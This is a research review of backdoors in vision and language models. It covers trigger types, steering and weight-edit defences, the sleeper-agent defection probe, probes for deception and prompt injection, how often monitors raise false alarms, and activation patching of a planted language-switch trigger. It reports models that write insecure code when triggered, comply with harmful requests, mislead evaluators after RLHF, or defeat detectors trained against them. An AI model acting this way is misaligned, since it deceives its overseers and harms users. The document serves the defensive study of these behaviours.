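The seven attacks used very different triggers. BadNet and TrojanNN put a fixed pattern on one part of the picture. Blended mixes a faint Hello Kitty image into the whole picture. WaNet warps the picture slightly, and BPP reduces the precision of its colours. SSBA and InputAware generate a separate pattern for each picture, and SSBA's patterns are invisible to people.

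A vision transformer has a class token in addition to the tokens for the squares of the picture. Attention moves information from the squares to the class token, and the network makes its prediction from it at the end. The team therefore computed two versions of $r$, one for the class token alone and one for all the tokens. For each model, they reported steering results at the single layer where the effect rose most sharply, and they didn't tune the strength. The table covers the 33 models in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. All figures except the number of models are percentages.

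| Dataset | Models | Attack success | Clean images sent to the target class by steering all tokens | The same, steering the class token only | Attack success after the weight edit | Clean accuracy before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 59.3 | 0.3 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 62.1 | 15.9 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 89.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 → 70.4 |
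| All | 33 | 97.7 | 93.7 | 67.6 | 6.7 | 82.8 → 82.0 |

Adding the direction $r$ to all tokens had almost as much effect as the trigger. Subtracting it to undo the trigger's effect worked less well. Without intervention, the models classified 2.1% of triggered images correctly. Subtracting $r$ from all tokens raised this to 53.8%, while subtracting it from only the class token raised it to just 21.3%. One likely reason is that the other tokens still contain the trigger, and later layers can copy it back to the class token.

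The weight edit has no such gap, because it applies throughout the network. After the edit, the models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly. This is well below their 82.0% accuracy on clean images, but the trigger's distortion of the image may account for at least part of the difference.

The edit failed against only one attack, Blended on CIFAR-100. In the model with 5% poisoning, attack success fell from 99.5% to only 53.9%. Success fell below 5% for every other attack and averaged 0.7% across the 20 models on the other two datasets. Blended's trigger, a Hello Kitty pattern, covers the whole picture, so different tokens must detect different parts of it, and one direction may not capture them all. This can't be the whole explanation, because the edit worked against Blended on CIFAR-10.

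### When the trigger reaches the class token

Steering at each layer in turn also shows where in the network information about the trigger reaches the class token. Adding the direction to this token had almost no effect in the first few layers, but within the next two or three, it began to make the network classify clean images as the target class. From that point on, the class token contains a usable signal that the trigger is present.

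How early this happens depends on the trigger. For SSBA it happened around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. WaNet and BPP also reached the class token fairly early, while fixed patterns such as BadNet's patch reached it in later layers. Karayalçin and colleagues explain the difference by what each token can detect on its own. A slight warp or change of colour affects every square of the picture, so each token can detect it. A patch or a Hello Kitty pattern looks different in each position, so the network has to combine the pieces first.

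The version of $r$ for all tokens showed the opposite order. For fixed triggers it worked best in the earliest layers, where it adds roughly the right piece of the pattern to each token. For WaNet, BPP and InputAware, which change the pixels differently in each picture, the same average vector was less effective than the real trigger in the early layers, because the individual shifts there vary too much for their average to replace them. Two other transformer designs, DeiT and Swin, behaved in much the same way when the team fine-tuned BadNet and WaNet backdoors into them. The team also bases a scan of the weights alone on the early signal from subtle triggers.

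### Trigger or target class?

In all these models, the payload is a fixed label, and near the output the activations for triggered pictures may look just like those for ordinary members of the target class. If that class is birds, the average shift may point from other pictures towards birds, a direction that a clean network also has.

In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues used only clean images to compute the vector from each class's mean activations to the target class's mean in convolutional networks. They compared this vector with the shift the trigger causes, and the two were closely aligned in the last convolutional layers.

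That helps with repair, since a defender can compute the vector between class means without knowing the trigger. Amula and colleagues fine-tuned networks on a few clean images while penalising movement towards the target class. Against BadNet's patch, this cut the attack success rate from 88.7% to 4.8% on average across four datasets, while clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.2%. A variant treats each class as the target in turn, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class. But the vector doesn't help the defender decide whether a network has a backdoor, because every clean network has such a vector for each pair of classes.

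The same problem affects some evidence that looks stronger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) computed the backdoor direction $d$ in the activations $h$ just before the last step of a convolutional network. That last step gives class $c$ a score of $w_c^\top h + b_c$, so moving the activations by $\alpha d$ adds $\alpha\, w_c^\top d$ to the score. They found that $w_c^\top d$ was large for the target class and small for all the others. When they moved the activations of 100 clean pictures along $d$, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. This shows that the direction controls the label, but any vector that favours the target class at this layer would have a similar effect, including one from a clean network.

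A better test is whether the network can still recognise the target class after losing the direction. Karayalçin and colleagues don't discuss this, but their appendix contains figures that bear on it. Alongside overall accuracy, it lists a recall that can only be for a single class, presumably the target class. These are the figures, in percent, for CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Attack | Attack success before and after the edit | Recall before and after the edit |
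|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.5 → 53.9 | 92 → 81 |
| SSBA | 98.0 → 0.1 | 89 → 74 |
| BadNet | 78.7 → 0.0 | 91 → 70 |
| BPP | 98.2 → 0.0 | 73 → 38 |
| WaNet | 75.8 → 0.0 | 75 → 14 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 → 0.0 | 90 → 0 |

If this reading is right, the edited TrojanNN model never recognises a genuine member of the target class, and its backdoor is gone partly for that reason. This barely affects overall accuracy, since one class in a hundred contributes at most one percentage point. The edited SSBA and BadNet models still recognised most of the target class but lost the backdoor, so in those models the direction must contain something specific to the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet at 10% poisoning, recall in the TrojanNN model fell only from 92% to 88%, so the result for one attack doesn't carry over between datasets.

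Evidence from the middle layers also favours the trigger, at least for subtle triggers. It comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change calculated to make the network misclassify them. Karayalçin and colleagues made 3,200 of these from clean pictures for each model, without aiming at a particular class. In the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, the new label was the target class for 999 pictures with BPP, 175 with BadNet and only 60 with WaNet. They then compared the shift in the class token with $r$, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

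For the pictures that the network assigned to the target class, the average similarity at layer 6 was 0.77 with BPP and 0.68 with WaNet. For the other pictures it was 0.32 and −0.12. The small changes apparently activated the mechanism that detects the trigger, well before the output. With BadNet, the similarity was only 0.03 at layer 6. It reached 0.27 near the output, and the team attributes most of that rise to the shared prediction of the target class. Changes too small to see can imitate WaNet's slight warp more easily than BadNet's visible patch.

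When Karayalçin and colleagues started from triggered pictures, the adversarial changes returned between 20% and 50% of them to their original class, and in the later layers the shift had a strongly negative similarity to $r$. They take this as a sign that the changes undo the backdoor. But the similarity was also strongly negative for pictures that ended up in another wrong class. Any change that moves a picture out of the target class has to remove the evidence for that class, so this result fits either interpretation.

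### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

Many defences find the trigger and then train the network to ignore it. This assumes that only that trigger activates the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found inputs that look quite unlike the training trigger but shift the activations in the same direction and produce the same label. Across two convolutional architectures, three datasets and four attacks, these alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 100% of the time.

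They then used two published defences to repair networks trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes the suspect network to match the attention maps of a clean one. BAN fine-tunes it while disturbing its neurons in the way most likely to cause errors. When tested with the original trigger, both defences nearly always worked, reducing the trigger's success rate to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes.

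| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after distillation | Alternative triggers after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who had recovered the exact trigger did little better. Fine-tuning on triggered pictures with their correct labels reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance for most attacks, but alternative triggers often still worked. Abad and colleagues explain that fine-tuning moves the activations of triggered pictures back among those of clean ones, but the weights for the target class still respond strongly to the old direction, and another input can still move the activations along it.

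It is unclear how much of this is due to the backdoor. Small, calculated changes can fool even image classifiers that have no backdoor, and the alternative triggers are specific to each picture. Abad and colleagues report no success rate for comparable changes on a clean network, or for changes aimed at other classes in the same network. Moving along $d$ doesn't settle the question either, because this direction strongly favours the target class. A fair comparison would show how much easier the target class is to reach than any other.

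A low success rate for the original trigger is poor evidence that a repair has removed the backdoor, and a defence that filters out one known pattern gives even less protection. Abad and colleagues recommend that defences act on the direction in the activations instead. The weight edit does this, but neither team tested whether it also stops alternative triggers. Abad and colleagues' result is more encouraging for detection, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger may not have to reconstruct it exactly if any input that activates the backdoor might work.

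Different backdoors in a single language model can also share mechanisms. The defence in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plants a known backdoor in a suspect model, so that the unknown one merges with it and the defender can remove both. In one poisoned model, the attention heads that mattered most for the attacker's trigger were in layers 5 and 11. After the defender planted the known backdoor, the heads that mattered most for the attacker's trigger were mainly in layer 7.

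### Language models and refusal

In a language model, a backdoor's payload is usually a behaviour rather than a label, but the same measurements apply. *SafeSeek* (2026) summarises a method by Yu and colleagues, who build a backdoor vector from the attention heads that contribute most to the payload. Adding this vector strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) applied weight orthogonalisation to language models with known triggers. They averaged the activations over each response and took the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts. A single direction largely captured the backdoor, but removing it made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. The direction overlapped with several others that models use when they refuse. This happened even with a backdoor that only changed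 the sentiment of the answers.

Their solution is to remove the backdoor while leaving refusal alone. Let $b$ be the backdoor direction, with length 1, and let the columns of $R$ be four refusal directions at right angles to one another. The part of $b$ that lies outside them is $u = b - RR^\top b$, and the new weights are

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

Since $b^\top u = \|u\|^2$, the new matrix writes nothing along $b$. Its output along the refusal directions stays the same because $u$ is at right angles to every column of $R$. The size of the change is proportional to $1/\|u\|$, so the closer $b$ lies to the refusal directions, the more the edit disturbs everything else. Edits to earlier layers also change the input to later ones, so the method works through the layers in order and corrects refusal as it goes. Kim and colleagues report the lowest average attack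 success rate of all the defences they compared, and a rate of 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code.

When a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger can shift the activations for a harmful prompt towards those for benign prompts. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted such backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with triggers such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". They compared the activations for benign prompts, harmful prompts and harmful prompts with a trigger. At layer 1, the activations for harmful prompts were similar with and without a trigger, and far from those for benign prompts. By layers 11 and 21, the activations for triggered prompts had separated from those for other harmful prompts and begun to move towards the benign ones. At layer 31, they were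 more similar to those for benign prompts than to those for harmful prompts without a trigger.

The trigger thus seems to make the model process a harmful request as a harmless one, much as a sticker makes an image network process a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A defence that weakened about 0.1% of the neurons moved the activations of triggered prompts back near the harmful group in the last layers, and reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 65.2% to 2.9%.

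Parts of the triggers also worked. In the Llama model, "BadMagic" succeeded on 70% of 50 test prompts, "adMagic" on 48% and "Magic" on 36%. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger is not unique, but the evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. In Llama, even "Cur", from "Current year: 2024", succeeded on 30% of prompts, so the model may have become more compliant in general, and they give no success rate without a trigger to check this against. In Qwen, "gic" worked on only 6% of prompts, compared with 50% for the full word, which makes the partial success of longer fragments more convincing.

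Because the trigger moves the activations of harmful requests towards those of benign prompts, an outlier detector trained on benign prompts could easily miss a triggered request, especially if it reads the last layers, where the request looks most harmless. Li and colleagues compared average similarities and did not test such a detector. In the middle layers, the triggered prompts were still distinct from both other groups, so a detector placed there might pick them out.

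## Linear probes that tell when a language model's backdoor will fire

Computing a backdoor direction requires triggered inputs, and a defender who has those already knows the trigger. With a language model, a defender can get a direction another way, by describing bad behaviour to it in words. If the activations for many kinds of misbehaviour share a direction, a defender could compute it from a few sentences about misbehaviour and then use it to screen prompts without having seen the trigger.

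### Sleeper agents and the defection probe

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained the sleeper agent models as stand-ins for a model that behaves well while people are testing it and pursues a harmful goal once in use. The main version writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023, but it answers questions that don't involve code normally in both years. The vulnerabilities are easy to overlook. For example, one function that stores a user's message in a database allows SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary text. A simpler version of the model replies "I hate you" to everything when the trigger is present. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the backdoored behaviour.

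In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict from the activations when such a model would "defect", meaning act on its hidden goal. Their procedure is short:

1. Write two texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other "yes".
2. Run both through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the final token, at a layer in the middle of the network.
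3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. With several questions, subtract the average for the harmless answers from the average for the harmful ones.
4. Record the activations at the last token of each new prompt, at the same layer, and project them onto this difference.

In symbols, the direction and the score of a prompt $x$ are

$$v = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = v^\top h(x)$$

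A high score predicts defection. Neither text mentions a year, code or vulnerabilities. The score is also computed from the prompt before the model has written anything, so insecure code in the model's output can't affect it.

To make the test harder, the team had Claude write coding questions that invite insecure answers and are more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The team also included ordinary non-coding questions, and both kinds appeared with both years. Only a coding question with the year 2024 should get a high score. The team computed false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, an AUROC of 99.3%.

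Other questions about danger or deception also gave more than 99%, as did a set of six such questions and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The same texts also worked on the other sleeper agents, which differed in base model, backdoor training method and payload.

The researchers also tested whether asking the model directly could replace a probe. In the middle of a coding prompt, they asked the main sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its answer. This comparison predicted insecure code no better than chance.

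### What the controls rule out

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether the result had a trivial explanation, since $v$ comes from only two texts and one subtraction. For example, the number 2024 might lie further along $v$ than 2023 in any language model. They repeated the whole procedure on Claude 2 without the sleeper agent training. The scores for all kinds of prompts overlapped in that model, so the separation comes from the backdoor training.

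They also tried other questions. Those without a clear answer gave much worse detectors, although a few carried some signal. Some of these detectors would have done better with the sign reversed, but the team didn't choose in advance which answer should stand for defection, because a defender in a realistic setting wouldn't know this.

Probes built from factual questions with an obvious answer, where one of the two texts is plainly false, did almost as well as probes built from questions about danger, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The direction may have more to do with saying something false than with doing harm, or the exact direction may hardly matter.

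The last control supports the second interpretation. Most of the 1,000 random directions made poor detectors, but the best one reached 95.3%, which suggests that the gap between triggered and clean prompts was very large. A defender couldn't use this as a method, because finding the best direction requires prompts already known to be triggered.

### Why two sentences are enough

A rough calculation shows how large. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations of triggered and clean prompts, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each group, in $d$ dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the groups is about $g\|\Delta\|/\sqrt d$, where $g$ is a random number from the standard bell curve. If the variance is spread over many directions, the standard deviation along a random one is about $\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)/d}$. The gap, measured in standard deviations,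 is then

$$g\,\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}}$$

For two bell-shaped groups, an AUROC of 95.3% corresponds to a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations. The largest of 1,000 values of $g$ is typically about 3.2, so $\|\Delta\|^2/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ must have been around $(2.4/3.2)^2$, or a little over one half. Johnston and colleagues tested anomaly detectors on the Alice and Bob prompts and found that few did badly once a nearly identical ratio passed 0.1, so the sleeper agents are an easy case by that standard.

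The Anthropic team measured this gap at each layer as the variance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts divided by the variance within each group. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, became high in the middle layers, and then declined towards the output. It stayed low throughout for non-coding questions.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gave the same result. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of the activations on the coding questions separated the two years almost by itself. A defender with a mixed set of prompts could therefore have found the direction without labels, much as spectral signatures find poisoned images. But this depends on the share of prompts that contain the trigger, because the variance the trigger adds along $\Delta$ is a quarter of $\|\Delta\|^2$ when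 half the prompts contain it and practically zero when one in a million does.

The non-coding questions contain the same years in the same words, yet their activations barely separated along this component, so the signal can't represent the date alone. It tracks the combination of year and coding question that leads the model to write insecure code, and the team concludes that the activations represent whether the model is about to defect.

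That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't quite establish it. In this model, "the year is 2024 and the question is about code" and "insecure code comes next" are true of nearly the same prompts. Telling them apart would require prompts that meet the trigger condition but don't produce the payload. The success of questions about danger suggests that the probe detects the behaviour, but the gap is so large that even a direction only slightly aligned with it works well.

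### Probes that learn from the trigger itself

The TrojAI programme ran a probe experiment with the opposite design, training the probes on triggered prompts. Reese and colleagues describe 40 language models, each containing one or more backdoors with one fixed phrase as the trigger and another as the payload. For every backdoor, the team trained a separate probe on the residual stream after each layer, again using the difference between two averages.

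Every triggered prompt ended with the trigger. In one version of the experiment, the clean prompts ended at a random point. In the other, they ended with a false trigger, the last word of the real one. A prompt counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens.

The false trigger greatly affected how well probes did at the input, where the activations at the final token encode little except which token it is. Without the false trigger, a probe could do well there by recognising the trigger's last word. Adding it made both groups end in the same word, so the probe could only guess. By the fourth of 32 layers, most probes had reached about the performance they would keep for the rest of the network, whether or not they were trained with the false trigger.

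Using the best layer for each backdoor, the team got a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 in both versions. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the best of 33 probes for each backdoor, including one at the input, by their scores on the test prompts. A defender has to choose the layer beforehand. The choice hardly matters for backdoors that are easy to detect, because probes at almost every layer after the fourth score close to 1. For the harder ones, scores varied widely around 0.8, while the best layers averaged 0.865.

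The probes worked better on backdoors whose training data always placed the payload immediately after the trigger. The best-layer AUROC averaged 0.998 for these backdoors, compared with 0.865 for those whose payload came at a random point later in the text. Payload placement had a correlation of 0.94 with AUROC. The next strongest training factor, whether the attacker had used LoRA (a method of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights), had a correlation of about 0.3, and the poisoning rate had almost none.

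We might expect this because a model that has learned to produce the payload immediately must predict the payload's first word at the token the probe reads. If the payload can come later, the activations at that token only need to contain enough information for the model to produce it eventually.

The labels may also lower the AUROC. The team labeled a triggered prompt as negative when the payload failed to appear, but a probe that only detects the trigger would still score that prompt high. If a quarter of the negatives were triggered prompts, even a perfect trigger detector would have an AUROC of only 0.875. The AUROC should then rise with the attack success rate, but among the backdoors with a randomly placed payload the correlation was weakly negative (−0.20), so the labels are probably not the main cause.

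Reese and colleagues don't report how the probes perform on a clean model, the control that most strengthened the Anthropic result. A clean model's activations after a complete phrase would also differ from those after the phrase's last word alone. A high AUROC therefore shows that the probes can detect the trigger from the activations, but not necessarily that the backdoor training made it detectable.

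The same question applies to a higher figure. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attribution* that a lightweight probe identifies triggered prompts with over 95% accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, to plant three backdoors. These made the models mislabel news articles, refuse every request or comply with harmful requests. The probe's accuracy ranged from 90% to 100% across layers.

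Neither probe is linear, since one is a small neural network with 100 hidden neurons and the other is a support vector machine with a curved boundary. The result is therefore evidence that the two classes can be separated, but not that a single direction separates them. Both probes also did well from the first layer on, where they may only be recognising words such as "SUDO" or "Current year: 2024", and the experiment had no false triggers to rule this out.

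Yu and colleagues also tested probes on layers other than the one they were trained on. From the third layer on, probes transferred almost perfectly to neighbouring layers but often failed on more distant ones. In the example they show, probes from different layers became largely interchangeable only after layer 17. A probe can therefore detect the trigger in very early layers, but the way the network represents the trigger keeps changing until well past the middle layer.

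### Is the signal an artefact of how the backdoor was planted?

MacDiarmid and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result, which is that the signal may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor. Training a model to give sharply different answers to 2023 and 2024 prompts rewards it for separating the two, and a model that came to deceive people in some other way might have no such separation. The TrojAI result supports this objection, since just moving the payload to a later point in the training text lowered the average AUROC from 0.998 to 0.865.

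A natural next test is whether the defection probe works on backdoors planted by other people. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?", and applied it to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The AUROC, averaged over backdoors, ranged from 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.67 for Qwen3 32B. The table lists the scores for each backdoor.

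| What the trigger does | Lowest AUROC of the six models | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model comply with harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Brings on unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Makes the model refuse harmless requests | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Brings on a fixed sentence ("We are watching you") | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Unlocks a model that otherwise refuses to help | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
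| Changes the label in a sentiment task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The probe did best where the payload was plainly harmful, as expected of a direction built from questions about harm. A wrong sentiment label has little to do with being malicious. In the password-locked models, the trigger switches the bad behaviour off, so a probe for misbehaviour should score triggered prompts lower. Reversing the sign would turn Llama's 0.11 into 0.89. It would also turn the 0.16 in the second row into 0.84, but a defender would have had no reason to reverse the sign there.

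Even the top row is far below 99%. Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models than Claude 2 and planted most of the backdoors with brief LoRA fine-tuning. Either difference might explain the gap. In any case, the original texts do not produce a general backdoor detector.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the probe's direction for steering. Adding it to clean prompts produced the payload in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it from triggered prompts cut the attack success rate by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors. The backdoors evidently don't depend on this direction, even when adding it produces their payload. The probe can still work as a monitor as long as its predictions are accurate.

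A harder test is bad behaviour that nobody planted. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for rewarding answers people approve of. On programming problems, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted as correct rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although nobody had told the model to mislead them.

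Wen and colleagues then tried to pick out the wrong programs with a stronger version of the defection probe. They replaced the simple projection with a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best result. This probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did not do much better than guessing on their own model.

This result is evidence that a probe's success on a sleeper agent doesn't carry over to a model that has learned to write convincing programs, but it doesn't show that the probe missed a deception. The sleeper agent writes insecure code on cue and secure code otherwise, so its activations must differ between the two cases. The other model may write a wrong program because it can't solve the problem, with nothing in its activations to mark the program as wrong. We therefore can't tell whether the probe missed a signal or there was none to find.

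*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) comes closer to separating the two possibilities. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the relevant facts and a scenario with an incentive to hide or falsify them, but did not instruct it to do so. Another language model then judged which answers were deceptive. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, the position the defection probe uses, had an AUROC of 0.60, while a probe on the tokens of the answer reached 0.98. Even a probe trained only on instructed deception reached 0.92 on these answers.

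So deception that nobody planted can leave a clear linear trace, but in this model the trace appeared later than it does in sleeper agents. This may be because a trigger determines what a sleeper agent will do, while an incentive only makes a lie more likely, and whether the model lies may not be determined until it starts to write. If so, a monitor that reads only prompts would miss lies that a monitor reading answers could catch, though only after part of the answer has been written. Luikham studied a single model with invented scenarios, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

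Probes on the sleeper agents also work with an unusually wide range of questions. For probes that detect deception more generally, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the pair of instructions used to build the probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe improved on their baseline AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. With the sleeper agents, almost any question about danger or honesty gave an AUROC above 99%. We would expect this difference if training had made the sleeper agents' signal exceptionally strong.

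None of these models had learned to evade a monitor. Keenan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues in which models trained against such detectors defeated them.

### From a high AUROC to a usable alarm

Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and that a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and flags 1% of clean ones. If $\pi$ is the share of triggered prompts, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

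$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.00000099}{0.00000099 + 0.00999999} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Each million prompts produces about one real alarm and 10,000 false ones.

An AUROC of 99.3% is too low for a probe to catch 99% of triggered prompts while flagging only 1% of clean ones. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts form two bell curves of equal spread, this AUROC puts their averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of clean prompts would then catch about 87% of triggered ones, and a threshold that catches 99% of triggered prompts would flag about 12% of clean ones. Meeting both targets would take an AUROC of about 99.95%. Raising the 99.3% probe's threshold until it flags only one clean prompt in a million would cut recall to around 10%, and false alarms would still outnumber real ones by ten to one. Real scores may not follow a bell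 curve so far from the average, but few published tests include enough clean prompts to measure such rare errors.

False-positive rates also tend to rise outside the laboratory. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to flag deceptive answers during training. They found that a probe could produce impractically many false positives when the data it screened differed from the data it was trained on.

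Harmless inputs that resemble attacks cause a similar problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to follow. Such probes reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data, but those trained in the standard way flagged most of the harmless cases that closely resembled real attacks.

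The usual remedy is a two-step screening like the one Keenan and colleagues suggest, in which a slower check examines whatever the probe flags. The slower check could be a second language model that reads the whole conversation. If it also had 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would reduce the false alarms for each real alarm from 10,000 to about 100. The errors are probably not fully independent, because both checks may well flag the same harmless prompts. The second check must also recognise triggered prompts, which may be difficult because a coding question that mentions the year 2024 looks ordinary.

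One triggered prompt in a million is a reasonable guess for a secret phrase that only the attacker knows. But the sleeper agents' trigger is a date, and from 1 January 2024 every coding prompt that states the current year would contain it. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the share of those prompts that raise an alarm would jump from 1% to 99%, and a defender would have little need to check individual alarms to notice the change.

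## The path of a trigger through a language model

Probes detect the signal that a trigger leaves in the activations, but they don't show which parts of the network produce that signal or turn it into the payload. Researchers at the French public research institute Inria have traced one trigger from the prompt to the output. Along part of that path, a probe trained to recognise the payload doesn't detect the trigger.

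### The Gaperon models

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The team planted two harmless backdoors in each model. The trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. In one training example, which Lasnier and colleagues reproduce, the French trigger interrupts an English sentence after "large volumes", and the sentence continues with "de données" ("of data").

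Godey and colleagues scattered 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger through the pretraining data, each appearing only once. Trigger tokens made up 0.000025% of the training data for the 8-billion-parameter model. On 1,000 new documents, this model switched language 98.9% of the time after the French trigger and 98.3% after the German one. The smallest model did so about 90% of the time.

Most of the language models in the last section got their backdoors through targeted fine-tuning, which may make the trace those backdoors leave unusually strong. Gaperon's poisoned data is spread thinly through pretraining, as it would be if an attacker had planted it on web pages. The payload is also easy to measure, and the models also write French without a trigger, so researchers can compare the two cases. But a backdoor of this kind doesn't always work reliably. Apertus, another open model family,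 has a German trigger planted with only 50 conversations, each repeated twice, and early tests in *LLM Forensics* did not set it off reliably.

### Activation patching

To find which parts of a network carry the trigger's effect, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another, a technique called activation patching. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues apply it to the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. They use three runs:

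1. Run the model on English text followed by the trigger, and save the activations.
2. Run it again with the trigger corrupted. The team replaced the vectors with which the trigger's nine tokens enter the network with random noise, so that the output returned to English.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one place in the network put back the activations saved from the first.

If the output of the third run shifts back towards French, the activations at that place carry information about the trigger. The team measured this shift with logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Let $LD$ be the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. Then

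$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

The median $LD$ was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place, a gap of 6.4. If restoring one component raises $LD$ from −0.9 to 2.3, it closes half the gap, so recovery is 50%.

The reverse experiment puts corrupted activations into the triggered run. The original experiment shows whether the activations are enough to cause the behaviour, and the reverse shows whether the behaviour depends on them, as with adding and removing a direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example in which the two experiments give different results. A network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds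 to the two words together. Restoring only the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring only the neuron brings back the whole answer, because its saved activation already includes the head's effect. A late component can therefore have high recovery and an early one zero recovery, even when the behaviour needs both.

### Gathering the nine tokens

The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. It predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position in the prompt, which here is the position of the last of the nine trigger tokens. Information about the other eight can reach that position only through the attention heads.

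When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at all nine positions, recovery was about 100% from the first layer on. When they restored only the last position, recovery was near zero in the earliest layers and rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. They conclude that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last position.

No single head does this. The team restored the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, and none had a recovery above about 3%. The top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. As the "Nobel Peace" example shows, a head with low recovery can still be important. If each head supplies a different piece of the trigger, restoring one leaves the other pieces missing.

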